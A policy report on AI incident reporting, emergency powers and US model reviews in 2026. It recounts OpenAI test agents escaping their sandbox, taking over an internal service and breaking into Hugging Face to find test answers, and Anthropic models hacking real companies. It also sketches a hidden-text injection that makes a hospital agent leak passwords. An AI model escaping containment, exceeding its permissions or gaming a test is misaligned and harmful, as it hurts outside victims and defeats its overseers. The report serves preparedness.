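As of late 2025, few companies had made firm promises to governments. Anthropic said it would notify a US government body if a model needed protections above the second level of its safety scale. Google DeepMind said it would "aim to share" information about a model that posed a serious risk the company had not dealt with. Both promises concern dangerous capabilities, so they wouldn't necessarily cover an accident with a model the company already considered safe enough to use. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, told the Future of Life Institute that it had a 24-hour procedure for contacting government agencies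 and had held a full emergency drill within the past year.

Some industries, such as banking and electricity, have information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), which collect warnings from members and pass them on to the rest. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed one for AI, led by the Department of Homeland Security with CAISI's help.

Experts seem to favour dedicated systems for sharing incidents and threats. More than 20 leaders and specialists contributed to the rankings in *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which put such systems second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage, and sixth in cost-effectiveness. Several of the report's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing, but they don't list a sharing centre among the recommendations likely to bring the firm business.

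A centre of this kind could spread a warning quickly, but its members would still decide what to share, so it couldn't replace a legal duty to report incidents.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed how these rules work in practice. OpenAI's technical report gives a detailed timeline of the events, which began two months before the attack.

In May, OpenAI's agents started leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software to sealed-off test machines. By 26 May some agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. Around that time an OpenAI team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security alert led staff to more of the same activity, but the on-call team advised that the test didn't need to stop. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator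 control of the service. The company blocked the routes they had used, told the service's maker about the flaw on 6 July and restarted its hacking tests the next day.

Agents were back on the internet by 8 July. They targeted Hugging Face as a possible source of the answers to their test, and from 11 to 13 July they broke in using login credentials exposed on the web and flaws in the company's systems. They ran their own commands on its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Mission Local, about 700 agents joined the attack. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

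Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask about its own data. OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved only on 20 July, after a separate alert. It told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

OpenAI also told officials, though it is unclear when. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, a company spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. Those authorities may have included CAISI. However, OpenAI's description of its initial response mentions neither CAISI nor AISI, although it names a security firm, two outside research groups and the affected companies.

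California's law probably didn't require a report. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), a legal analysis written that month, sets aside the three kinds of incident that require actual harm on the scale the law describes, then examines the deception clause. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but it was unclear whether they had deceived anyone or had just used every means available. It was even harder to show that the attack demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk, since nobody was hurt and the financial loss was limited.

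The law's exclusion for certain evaluations seems not to cover the one OpenAI was running, although KQED reported that it expressly does. The exclusion applies to tests designed to get a model to deceive its developer, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking ability in a sealed environment. Even so, Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local.

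It is less clear whether European rules required a report. The code of practice covers serious cybersecurity breaches, but the AI Act exempts research and testing on models before they go on the market. That exemption may not cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part and was already on sale, although the agents ran it with reduced safeguards. The Commission could not yet have enforced any duty to report.

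Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it went public within about a day, faster than the 72 hours New York will allow, so a shorter deadline would have made almost no difference. The delay came earlier, when OpenAI's staff saw agents reach the internet in May and take over an internal service in early July, but no law required the company to report either event to the state. OpenAI admits that some of these early signals could have triggered a faster response. An early warning might also have helped AISI, whose own hacking test began to go wrong on 25 July.

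OpenAI once opposed SB 53 but has since asked California to toughen it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told KQED that he still considered it strong but that the work wasn't finished. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that Wiener and lawmakers from New York and Illinois called for an industry-wide safety pact in September.

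### Anthropic's four incidents

According to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, Anthropic investigated its own models after the Hugging Face attack and discovered that several had already hacked into companies from environments that were supposed to be sealed. Meta then found the same thing.

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four such incidents. All happened during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the real internet. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but found no attempt at concealment. Anthropic counts AISI's incident separately.

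| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's four incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Break-in from 11 to 13 July, after warning signs from May | During earlier hacking tests; exact dates unclear |
| Discovery by the developer | 20 July | In a review after the Hugging Face attack |
| Notice to government | Yes, according to OpenAI; date unclear | Unclear |
| Public disclosure | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 30 July to 9 September |
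| Known role of AISI or CAISI | None | None |

The Next Web reports that none of these breakouts triggered California's law. The lack of concealment in Anthropic's case is good news about the models, but it also makes the law's deception clause harder to apply.

Another problem with deadlines that start at discovery is that a developer that never searches its old test records may never discover an incident, and so may never have one to report. In these cases, Anthropic found out that its models had broken into real companies only because it decided to check. A duty to report works much better alongside a duty to monitor, with a minimum standard for how carefully the company has to look.

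### A 24-hour rule

In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes that the developer decide in advance what counts as a warning sign. The proposal draws on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, which require companies to report some near-misses as well as accidents.

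Before releasing a frontier model, the developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable threat. The argument starts with a broad claim, such as that the model won't enable serious cyberattacks, and divides it into narrower claims that the developer can support with test results. One of these might be that the model can't help a technically skilled person with no security training find and exploit flaws in realistic software.

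An incident is any event that weakens one of the claims. Suppose a customer with no security training uses the model to break into a test server. Even though nobody was harmed, the break-in casts doubt on a claim, so the developer must notify a government agency immediately, and within 24 hours at the latest. The agency can coordinate emergency containment if necessary. It then investigates the cause, with extensive access to the model, and can require every relevant developer to fix the same weakness.

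The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the 24-hour deadline. Under SB 53, OpenAI's staff would have had to judge in early July whether agents taking over an internal service demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. Ortega's approach would have made the judgment much easier. If OpenAI had claimed in writing that agents under test could not take control of the systems around them, the discovery on 5 July would clearly have weakened that claim, and notice would have been due on 6 July, five days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

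However, Ortega's proposal as written covers only models already available to the public, so it would not have covered the research model behind most of the attack. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write such cases for internal models too, and the events of 2026 are a strong reason to do so.

The definition could also produce too many reports. Read literally, it covers every new jailbreak and every research paper showing that better tools make a model more capable. An agency that received hundreds of notices a week might miss a serious one. Developers would also have a reason to make vague claims, because an event can hardly weaken them. Ortega wants the burden to stay light until models acquire dangerous capabilities, but the leading models already have them.

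A workable rule would probably keep the 24-hour deadline for events that undermine a main claim and put the rest in a regular summary. Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reporting for many events, and would allow a more relaxed deadline for incidents like the Hugging Face attack. A later deadline makes sense for the full account, since the attack was over by 20 July, but less sense for the warning signs of 5 July, when OpenAI was about to restart the tests.

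Companies may also worry that a hurried report will be used against them in court. On the first day they may not know what happened, and a wrong guess could look like an admission or a false statement. The state laws already reduce this risk by letting developers amend their reports, and New York's law gives private citizens no right to sue over violations. Arnold and Llerena suggest allowing anonymous, combined reports for some purposes, so that companies aren't punished for finding problems. But an agency can't contain an emergency at an unnamed company, so an urgent notice has to identify the sender. It would be more practical to limit how prosecutors and regulators can use the first notice, while leaving the company liable for the harm.

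Leaks are a more serious danger. A full report on the events of 5 July would have described a flaw in software that other companies also used, one day before the software's maker heard about it. Anyone who stole the report could have attacked those companies. But a first notice can be limited to the fact that an incident has occurred, how serious it appears and whom to call, and the technical evidence can follow over a secure channel. Arnold and Llerena propose a similar two-step report for cases where writing a detailed one would distract engineers from containing the problem.

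Confidentiality rules can also be too strict. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict the sharing of companies' assessments of internal models, because the federal government will usually have to deal with a threat to national security. They also note that Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act allows confidential information to be shared with non-EU countries under suitable agreements. Officials in Brussels could therefore pass a warning to London or Washington, but only if those agreements were already in place.

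The receiving agency also has to understand the report. A state emergency office can contact hospitals and the police at night, but it may have nobody who can tell a serious loss of control from a broken test. CAISI and AISI have staff who can make that distinction, yet none of the American state laws requires anyone to send them a copy. A developer could send the same short notice to an emergency office and an institute with almost no extra effort.

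## Who would lead the response to an AI emergency, and who could stop a model?

Planners usually divide emergency work into four phases: prevention, detection, containment and recovery. An AI safety institute does most of its work on prevention. To detect, contain and recover from an emergency, it would depend on the model's developer, a cyber agency such as Britain's NCSC or America's CISA, and a civil emergency office such as the Cabinet Office in London or Cal OES in California.

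| Phase | Developer | AI safety institute | Cyber agency | Civil emergency office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Builds and repairs safeguards | Tests models and reports weaknesses | Advises organisations on protecting their networks | Decides which emergencies to plan for |
| Detection | Monitors how people use the model | Judges whether a model's behaviour is dangerous | Hears from victims of attacks | Hears from hospitals, utilities and the police |
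| Containment | Restricts the model or switches it off | Reproduces the fault and advises on restrictions | Helps victims isolate their machines | Coordinates departments and keeps services running |
| Recovery | Repairs the model and restores access | Tests the repair | Helps victims rebuild securely | Brings public services back |

The table shows what each body has the staff and access to do, not an official division of duties. For instance, only the developer can change the model, but it has no experience keeping ambulances running.

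A government without a plan for AI will probably give the lead to its cyber agency, which already handles emergencies at night. In Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the charity Good Ancestors argue that this would often be a mistake. Australia assigns a minister and a plan to each type of hazard, but AI has neither. The nearest type is a cyber incident, which affects the "confidentiality, integrity or availability" of systems or data. If a chatbot coaches somebody through making a biological weapon, nobody has broken into a system, and a cyber plan would involve the wrong people. Grundy and Sadler want a separate AI plan, with emergency managers meeting developers, data centre operators and safety institutes before a crisis.

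They also write that China is the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain that Chinese law divides every emergency into four phases much like those above. Guidelines from September 2025 apply these phases to generative AI, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity.

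Zhang and colleagues compare this system with frontier developers' safety policies, which commit a company in advance to certain protections if a model crosses a danger threshold. They find that the policies fit the first two phases, prevention and monitoring. The last two phases are therefore left largely to the state. They recommend that China make the policies compulsory, and compare this proposal to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. They add that China's existing AI rules mostly target harmful content and ordinary security problems. China has therefore settled where AI belongs in its emergency system but has done less to prepare for a catastrophe.

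### What the plans recommend

Britain has an elaborate system for emergency planning, but it handles AI badly. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that the national risk assessment ranks dangers by likelihood and impact, and leaves out emerging risks more than two years away. The national risk register treats AI as a long-running pressure rather than a possible sudden emergency. Ranking can also mislead planners about the dangers they do include. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's list from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not anticipate a virus that people without symptoms could spread.

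Mengesha and colleagues suggest asking which capabilities a government would need across many different crises, without first deciding which crisis is most likely. They considered four kinds of crisis: cyberattacks, biological attacks, loss of control over an AI system, and the use of AI to concentrate power. For each kind, they picked three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intends the harm, and looked for a scenario to match each of the eight combinations. This produced 28 scenarios in total. They then asked whether a given government capability would help in each scenario, whether a competent government could use it in time without preparation, and whether anything else could replace it.

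The team had time to rate only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and considers the results tentative. All but one of the 13 seemed to need preparation. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of them at once, so a single gap could ruin the response. Existing institutions coped better with cyberattacks and biological attacks.

Coordination between institutions ranked near the top under almost every way of setting priorities. The exception was a rule that counted only measures able to change the course of a crisis. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing a model already in use qualified in 32%, more than any other capability. If those figures hold up, a government should establish coordination first, because it is cheap and nearly always useful, but in about a third of the scenarios it would also need some way to restrict the model.

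The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published *Preparing for AI security incidents* in September 2025. Mengesha and colleagues think it covers one class of crisis in detail but leaves out the others. A specialised plan can still be useful, since officials responding to a cyberattack don't need advice about pandemics.

Someone also has to decide when an incident has become an emergency. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, found no clear threshold at which a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. It defines loss of control as human oversight failing to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. Waiting for certainty is risky, because containment may fail once a system controls significant resources.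 The report recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition and on criteria for detection, and that developers write procedures for raising the alarm and practise them regularly.

OpenAI's experience before the Hugging Face attack supports this recommendation. A written threshold might have made its on-call staff stop the test in June 2026, but only if the company had chosen the right one.

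Each organisation also plans alone. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that developers' policies concentrate on prevention and neglect what happens when it fails. Mengesha proposes a public registry of responses. An independent panel would write crisis scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file what they would do, when, and with what resources. A hospital group might file that it can work on paper for two days, while a developer files that it would need four days to replace a withdrawn model. The registry's staff could spot that conflict before it affected patients.

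Mengesha admits that companies have reasons to resist. Firm plans limit their options, and they pay for preparation that also benefits everyone else. The proposal therefore includes rewards for good plans, such as access to public computing, and bonds that a company would forfeit if it failed to act as promised. Governments could start the registry without the bonds and still learn a lot.

Chatham House, a London think tank, recommends giving the institutes a larger, formal role in crisis response. It wants allied institutes to form rapid-response teams of technical experts. It also wants governments to prepare emergency powers that take effect under conditions defined in advance, subject to court oversight and strict transparency. The institutes are a sensible choice as technical advisers, but researchers used to publishing careful reports would have to learn to give quick, uncertain answers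 at any hour.

### What governments and companies have rehearsed

When nobody has practised an emergency plan, it can be unclear who is in charge. After the WannaCry attack locked computers across the National Health Service (NHS) in 2017, Britain's National Audit Office found that the NHS had not rehearsed for a national cyberattack, and that it wasn't clear at first who should lead the response.

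In June 2024, CISA held the US government's first tabletop exercise with companies on an AI security incident, in which participants talked through an invented emergency. CISA held another that September and used the lessons in a playbook, published in January 2025, on how companies and agencies can share information about such incidents. Sharing is voluntary, and the playbook gives no agency the authority to restrict a model.

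Britain's Cabinet Office assessed all 23 of the country's emergency response capabilities in 2026, and for the first time a "red team" challenged the findings by looking for weaknesses. Mengesha and colleagues call this assessment the only active British route to preparing for a sudden AI emergency. They add that no body is responsible for identifying which capabilities AI would demand across departments.

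Chatham House runs its own scenario exercises, and Grundy and Sadler want Australia's emergency agency to include AI in its national exercises. The most useful exercise would probably be one in which a minister and a developer's chief executive must decide together whether to switch off a model. The American government and Anthropic faced a similar decision in June 2026.

### The export controls on Fable

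On 12 June 2026 the US government stopped a frontier model that was already on the market. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) calls it the first time Washington had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

Anthropic had released Fable 5, the public counterpart of Mythos 5 with much stronger safeguards, three days earlier. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around those safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the discovery to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos.

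The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order required the company to get a licence before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees. Americans could still legally use both models, but Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had switched both off for everyone.

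Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited in the order a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specifics. In its view, the bypass amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws, which other public models could also do. Katie Moussouris, a security executive whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's research, said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the findings.

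The administration gave a different account. According to Fortune (2026), the White House adviser David Sacks said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the government's request. Senior officials described the controls as a last resort after hours of asking the company to cooperate. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the NSA had been pressing for emergency controls before Fable's release, because Anthropic had widened access to Mythos. The bypass may therefore have triggered the order without being the main reason for it.

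Anthropic says that the US government and AISI took part in testing Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, and a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release. Three days later, a phone call from Jassy, the chief executive of Anthropic's investor Amazon, apparently had more influence than the testing or the approval. His warning may have been reasonable, since Amazon's researchers had found something new. But he took it straight to a cabinet member, and the public accounts don't show that anyone asked CAISI to assess it before the deadline.

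The legal basis was also doubtful. Lutnick relied on a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that the department had never used, according to an expert who spoke to Reuters. Other specialists pointed out that export rules don't cover remote access, which is how users reach these models. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

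The two sides settled before those doubts were resolved. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed, in Anthropic's words, that both were "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were that strong, it's unclear why the model had to go offline for 18 days.

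Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and quick notice of serious bypasses, and said it would set up a team to watch for reports of them around the clock. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. In the same month, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. American companies that know the government can control exports may restrict a model before they are ordered to.

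The Fable case shows that the US government can get a model switched off within hours if the developer is American and complies. But export law restricts access by nationality, which has little to do with how dangerous a model is. The order also cut off organisations that were using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own software.

### Other powers to stop a model

The developer of a closed model can usually stop it fastest, but nobody can switch off an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

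Congress is considering giving the government a more direct power. The House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would amend the Homeland Security Act to require certain companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the secretary of homeland security could order a company to slow or stop a system that can cause catastrophic harm. The secretary would first consult the commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI, and the director of national intelligence.

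A House bill would let the government order an emergency shutdown after a loss of control, or after unintended conduct that caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*. A company that defied the order could be fined up to $20 million a day. The bill covers only companies with large revenues from their models, and Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* puts the minimum at $500 million a year. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that Lieu wanted Congress to pass the bill before the end of the session.

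The bill would be a better tool than export law because it deals with harm directly and settles beforehand who decides. Its requirement that companies build and maintain a working shutdown switch might be as valuable as the power to order its use. However, except in loss-of-control cases, the government would have to wait until people had died or the damage was very large. A shutdown can also cause harm if hospitals or power companies rely on the model, so officials would need to know who uses it and for what.

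Britain has no law written specifically for AI emergencies. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, which includes disruption of health services. The need must be urgent, and existing law must be inadequate. The regulations expire after 30 days, or after seven if Parliament doesn't approve them. Ministers could presumably use them to ban British organisations from using a model, but they would find it much harder to enforce an order against a company whose staff and servers are in California.

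The EU's AI Office can order a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, but only on the EU market. The AI Act allows, but does not require, the office to hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first. Such a dialogue suits a slow dispute about risk better than a fast-spreading attack.

### The first 72 hours of an attack on hospitals

Suppose many hospitals use the same American model as an agent that reads referral letters and updates patient records. Attackers discover that hidden text in a letter can make the agent reveal the passwords it uses. At 10 p.m. on a Friday in England (2 p.m. in California), they use those passwords to lock the records of an English hospital trust and a hospital group in Sacramento. The powers and gaps described in this section are those of December 2026.

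The hospitals must first decide whether to disconnect their systems and work on paper. Their managers have the authority to do this and know which patients are in danger, but they don't know that the agent let the attackers in, so they may disconnect the wrong machines. The developer's logs would show the same hidden text at both hospitals, but the developer has no reason to look yet. The English trust calls the NCSC, and the Sacramento group calls the police and CISA.

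*The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026), a blogger's early proposal, advises a developer to spend the first six hours preserving evidence, before anyone settles on an explanation, by securing the logs and recording which version of the model was running. Hospitals need similar advice, because staff who wipe their machines to get back to work may destroy the letters that explain the attack.

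By Saturday morning the NCSC and CISA have compared their evidence and suspect the agent. They ask the developer to search its records for other victims. Its engineers could do this in an hour, but its lawyers worry about patients' data, and none of the published agreements gives AISI or CAISI a standing right to customers' logs. California's reporting law doesn't apply, since the harm is still far below its threshold. If the company wants to wait until Monday, the agencies can press it hard to act sooner, but they would need a court order or some other legal power to compel the search.

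If the company cooperates and finds the hidden text at 30 more hospitals, it then has to establish whether the fault lies in the model or in the software that connects it to the records. Xiyue argues that a developer shouldn't certify its own account, because it has financial and reputational reasons to prefer some answers. AISI and CAISI are the obvious independent testers if they already have the right version of the model and can call in staff on a Saturday. They should report how confident they are in their conclusions, because a first judgement can be wrong, as CAISI's was about the flaws in ChatGPT Agent.

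Somebody also has to warn the 30 hospitals, and several hundred others that use the agent. The NCSC and Cal OES have the standing to issue warnings, while the developer has the list of customers. Telling every hospital to disconnect all its AI tools would cause a lot of disruption on a Saturday night. A precise warning would cause much less, but it might show other criminals the method. The developer should probably contact its customers directly while the agencies confirm that the message is genuine. Arranging this takes a quick phone call if the developer and the agencies already know each other, and could take half a day if they don't.

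On Sunday, the developer wants to keep the agent running behind a new filter that removes hidden text. AISI's testers get past the filter in an afternoon, and the British health secretary, who has seen the list of cancelled operations, wants the agent switched off everywhere. The health secretary can get NHS hospitals to stop using it. Emergency regulations might extend the ban to private clinics, but they wouldn't protect patients in Sacramento or stop the attackers from using the same trick on banks.

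The US government has more influence over the company, but no legal power well suited to this emergency. If the Commerce Department used its export power as it did in June, the order would cut off the English hospitals and leave the Californian ones connected, unless the company again switched the model off for everybody. The Kill Switch Act isn't law, and even if it were, lawyers could dispute whether its phrase "unintended conduct" covers a model that criminals have deliberately misused. California's governor can declare a state of emergency and direct help to hospitals, but the state's AI law gives no one the power to shut a model down. The EU's AI Office could restrict the agent in the EU, but no hospital there has reported an attack.

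Some hospitals use the agent to check prescriptions against patients' allergies. Switching it off could harm their patients, and only those hospitals know how badly, but neither the minister nor the developer has asked them. Grundy and Sadler list several measures short of a shutdown, such as restricting access or returning to an earlier version of a service. On Sunday evening, the developer blocks the agent from opening outside letters or using passwords but still lets it read records. It doesn't need anyone's permission to do this.

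By Monday the news is public. Xiyue suggests dividing information by function. The public would learn whether access is limited, who is investigating and when to expect the next update, while only people who need the technical details for repairs would receive them. The Cabinet Office and Cal OES can make the public announcement, though each will want to go first and they may disagree about how many hospitals are affected.

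The hospitals then have to decide whether to reconnect. On Monday night, 72 hours after the attack began, the developer can show that a second filter stops every letter the attackers sent, but the hospital managers want to know whether it will also stop new ones. AISI is best placed to give them an independent opinion, but it doesn't certify systems as safe, and it has had the filter for only six hours. So the managers have to decide themselves, though they know less about the model than anyone else involved.

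## What changed when the United States made its model reviews secret?

Those managers could decide more easily if they knew what government testers had already learned about the model, but in the United States this has become harder to find out. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which made classified tests led by the NSA central to the government's model reviews. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. In August the White House finished the rules for the reviews and declined to release them.

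### What the order does

An executive order instructs federal agencies and can't by itself bind a company. The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cyber agency CISA 60 days to build a classified benchmark and design a voluntary review process.

The benchmark tests how well AI models can hack. A model that reaches a certain threshold is a "covered frontier model". The order gives no figure for the threshold, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that it is classified too. Because the benchmark covers only hacking, a model that is bad at hacking but could help somebody grow a pathogen would fall below the threshold, although AISI and CAISI test for both dangers.

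Under the order's review framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building would be covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, not before the public release as news reports usually say, so the public may wait longer.

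In return, the government's access is subject to requirements that protect the developer. These cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property, nondisclosure and "insider risk", meaning the risk that staff might leak or steal the model.

The order also states that nothing in its section on model reviews authorises a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model. Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that the administration could not lawfully have created one without a statute to rely on, and the order names none. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export law to force Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. This did not strictly contradict the order, because the limit applies only to that section and leaves powers under other laws untouched, though the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a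 De Facto Licensing System* calls it a "stark contradiction". A developer deciding whether to volunteer a model would probably care more about what happened to Anthropic than about that distinction.

### What is left for CAISI

| Body | Role in the model reviews under the order |
|---|---|
| NSA | Helps design the benchmark and framework; its director has the final say on the threshold |
| Treasury | Helps design both |
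| CISA | Helps design both; advises the NSA's director on the threshold |
| National cyber director and president's science adviser | Advise on the design and the threshold |
| Commerce Department, through NIST | Advises on the design |
| CAISI | Not named |

CAISI can still contribute through NIST. But the Commerce Department isn't among the bodies the NSA's director must consult about the threshold, despite CAISI's experience testing models.

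CAISI was already in a weak position. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, in April after four days in the job. The Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) complained in a letter to the Commerce Department on 13 August that CAISI still had no permanent director.

### The halt to publication

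The Wall Street Journal first reported the halt on 9 June, in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises that report. Citing unnamed sources, the Journal wrote that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. CAISI would keep testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman replied only that many agencies contributed to the president's AI agenda.

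Later accounts add little independent confirmation of the instruction. Republican senator Ted Budd referred to "reports" of it when he asked the White House on 30 June to let CAISI publish again, and Khanna also relied on "public reporting" in his letter.

CAISI still published some assessments. On 23 July, six weeks after the Journal's story, CAISI and AISI jointly published an assessment of Kimi K3. NIST also lists assessments of GLM-5.2, which came out on 16 June, and GLM-5.3, which came out on 14 August. All three are Chinese models with downloadable weights. In early December the list showed no new assessment of an American frontier model.

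The Kimi K3 assessment did contain results for American models. UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated network attack, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. But the text doesn't name those models, so readers can't tell which ones are far better than Kimi K3 at attacking a company's network.

The public evidence doesn't show whether the pause covered only American models from the start or officials made an exception for Chinese ones. Khanna says CAISI refused to publish findings on how Chinese AI manipulates content, so it doesn't seem to publish every finding about China.

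Some accounts also exaggerate what the public lost. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, but The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) wrongly describes them all as published. The earlier CAISI assessments for which NIST's list names a developer are of models from China's DeepSeek. So the public mostly lost the prospect of regular reports on American models.

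Businesses had found CAISI's published work useful. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) gives the example of CAISI's research on security flaws in DeepSeek's models, which helped companies avoid unsafe products. The public now depends heavily on Britain for independent government tests of American models. Britain's AISI named both OpenAI models when it published its Zero Energy results in December.

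### A finished framework that nobody may copy

The agencies' 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later a White House official told Axios that the framework was finished on time, but wouldn't describe its contents or say when companies would start using it. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. The official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

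Axios also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Semafor reported on 4 August that those three companies and Meta had not yet seen the details. Both reports could be true if the companies had seen a draft but not the final text.

That day, officials took company staff through the framework at the White House. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies among the attendees. The officials didn't let anyone scan or photograph the document, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), so even the companies that attended have had to work largely from memory. The officials also said they would hold a public event that month to promote the framework, according to Semafor's *White House's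 AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*.

### What has come out since

Most of what the public knows comes from people who were briefed. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model that has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. "National security risks" could include biological weapons, so this definition may be wider than the order's. But the framework doesn't clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". One source told Axios that, in effect, the government expects developers to know when they are building such a model.

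During the review, the model is kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Various officials take part, and no single office is in charge. "Employees" would have limited access. Nolan (2026) takes this to mean the developer's own staff in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. If that's right, the review would also limit a company's internal use of an unreleased model, which ordinary pre-release testing does not. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face came mostly from a model the company was using only internally. However, officials asked for models as close to launch as possible, so a company could use one internally for months before its review.

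The framework does not cover open-weight models. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer says the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3". This exclusion may also explain which assessments CAISI still publishes, since all three models on NIST's list since June were open-weight.

The final text contained no process for companies to report incidents publicly. Axios revealed this, and the task force's reporting rule followed a month later, but the framework remained unpublished.

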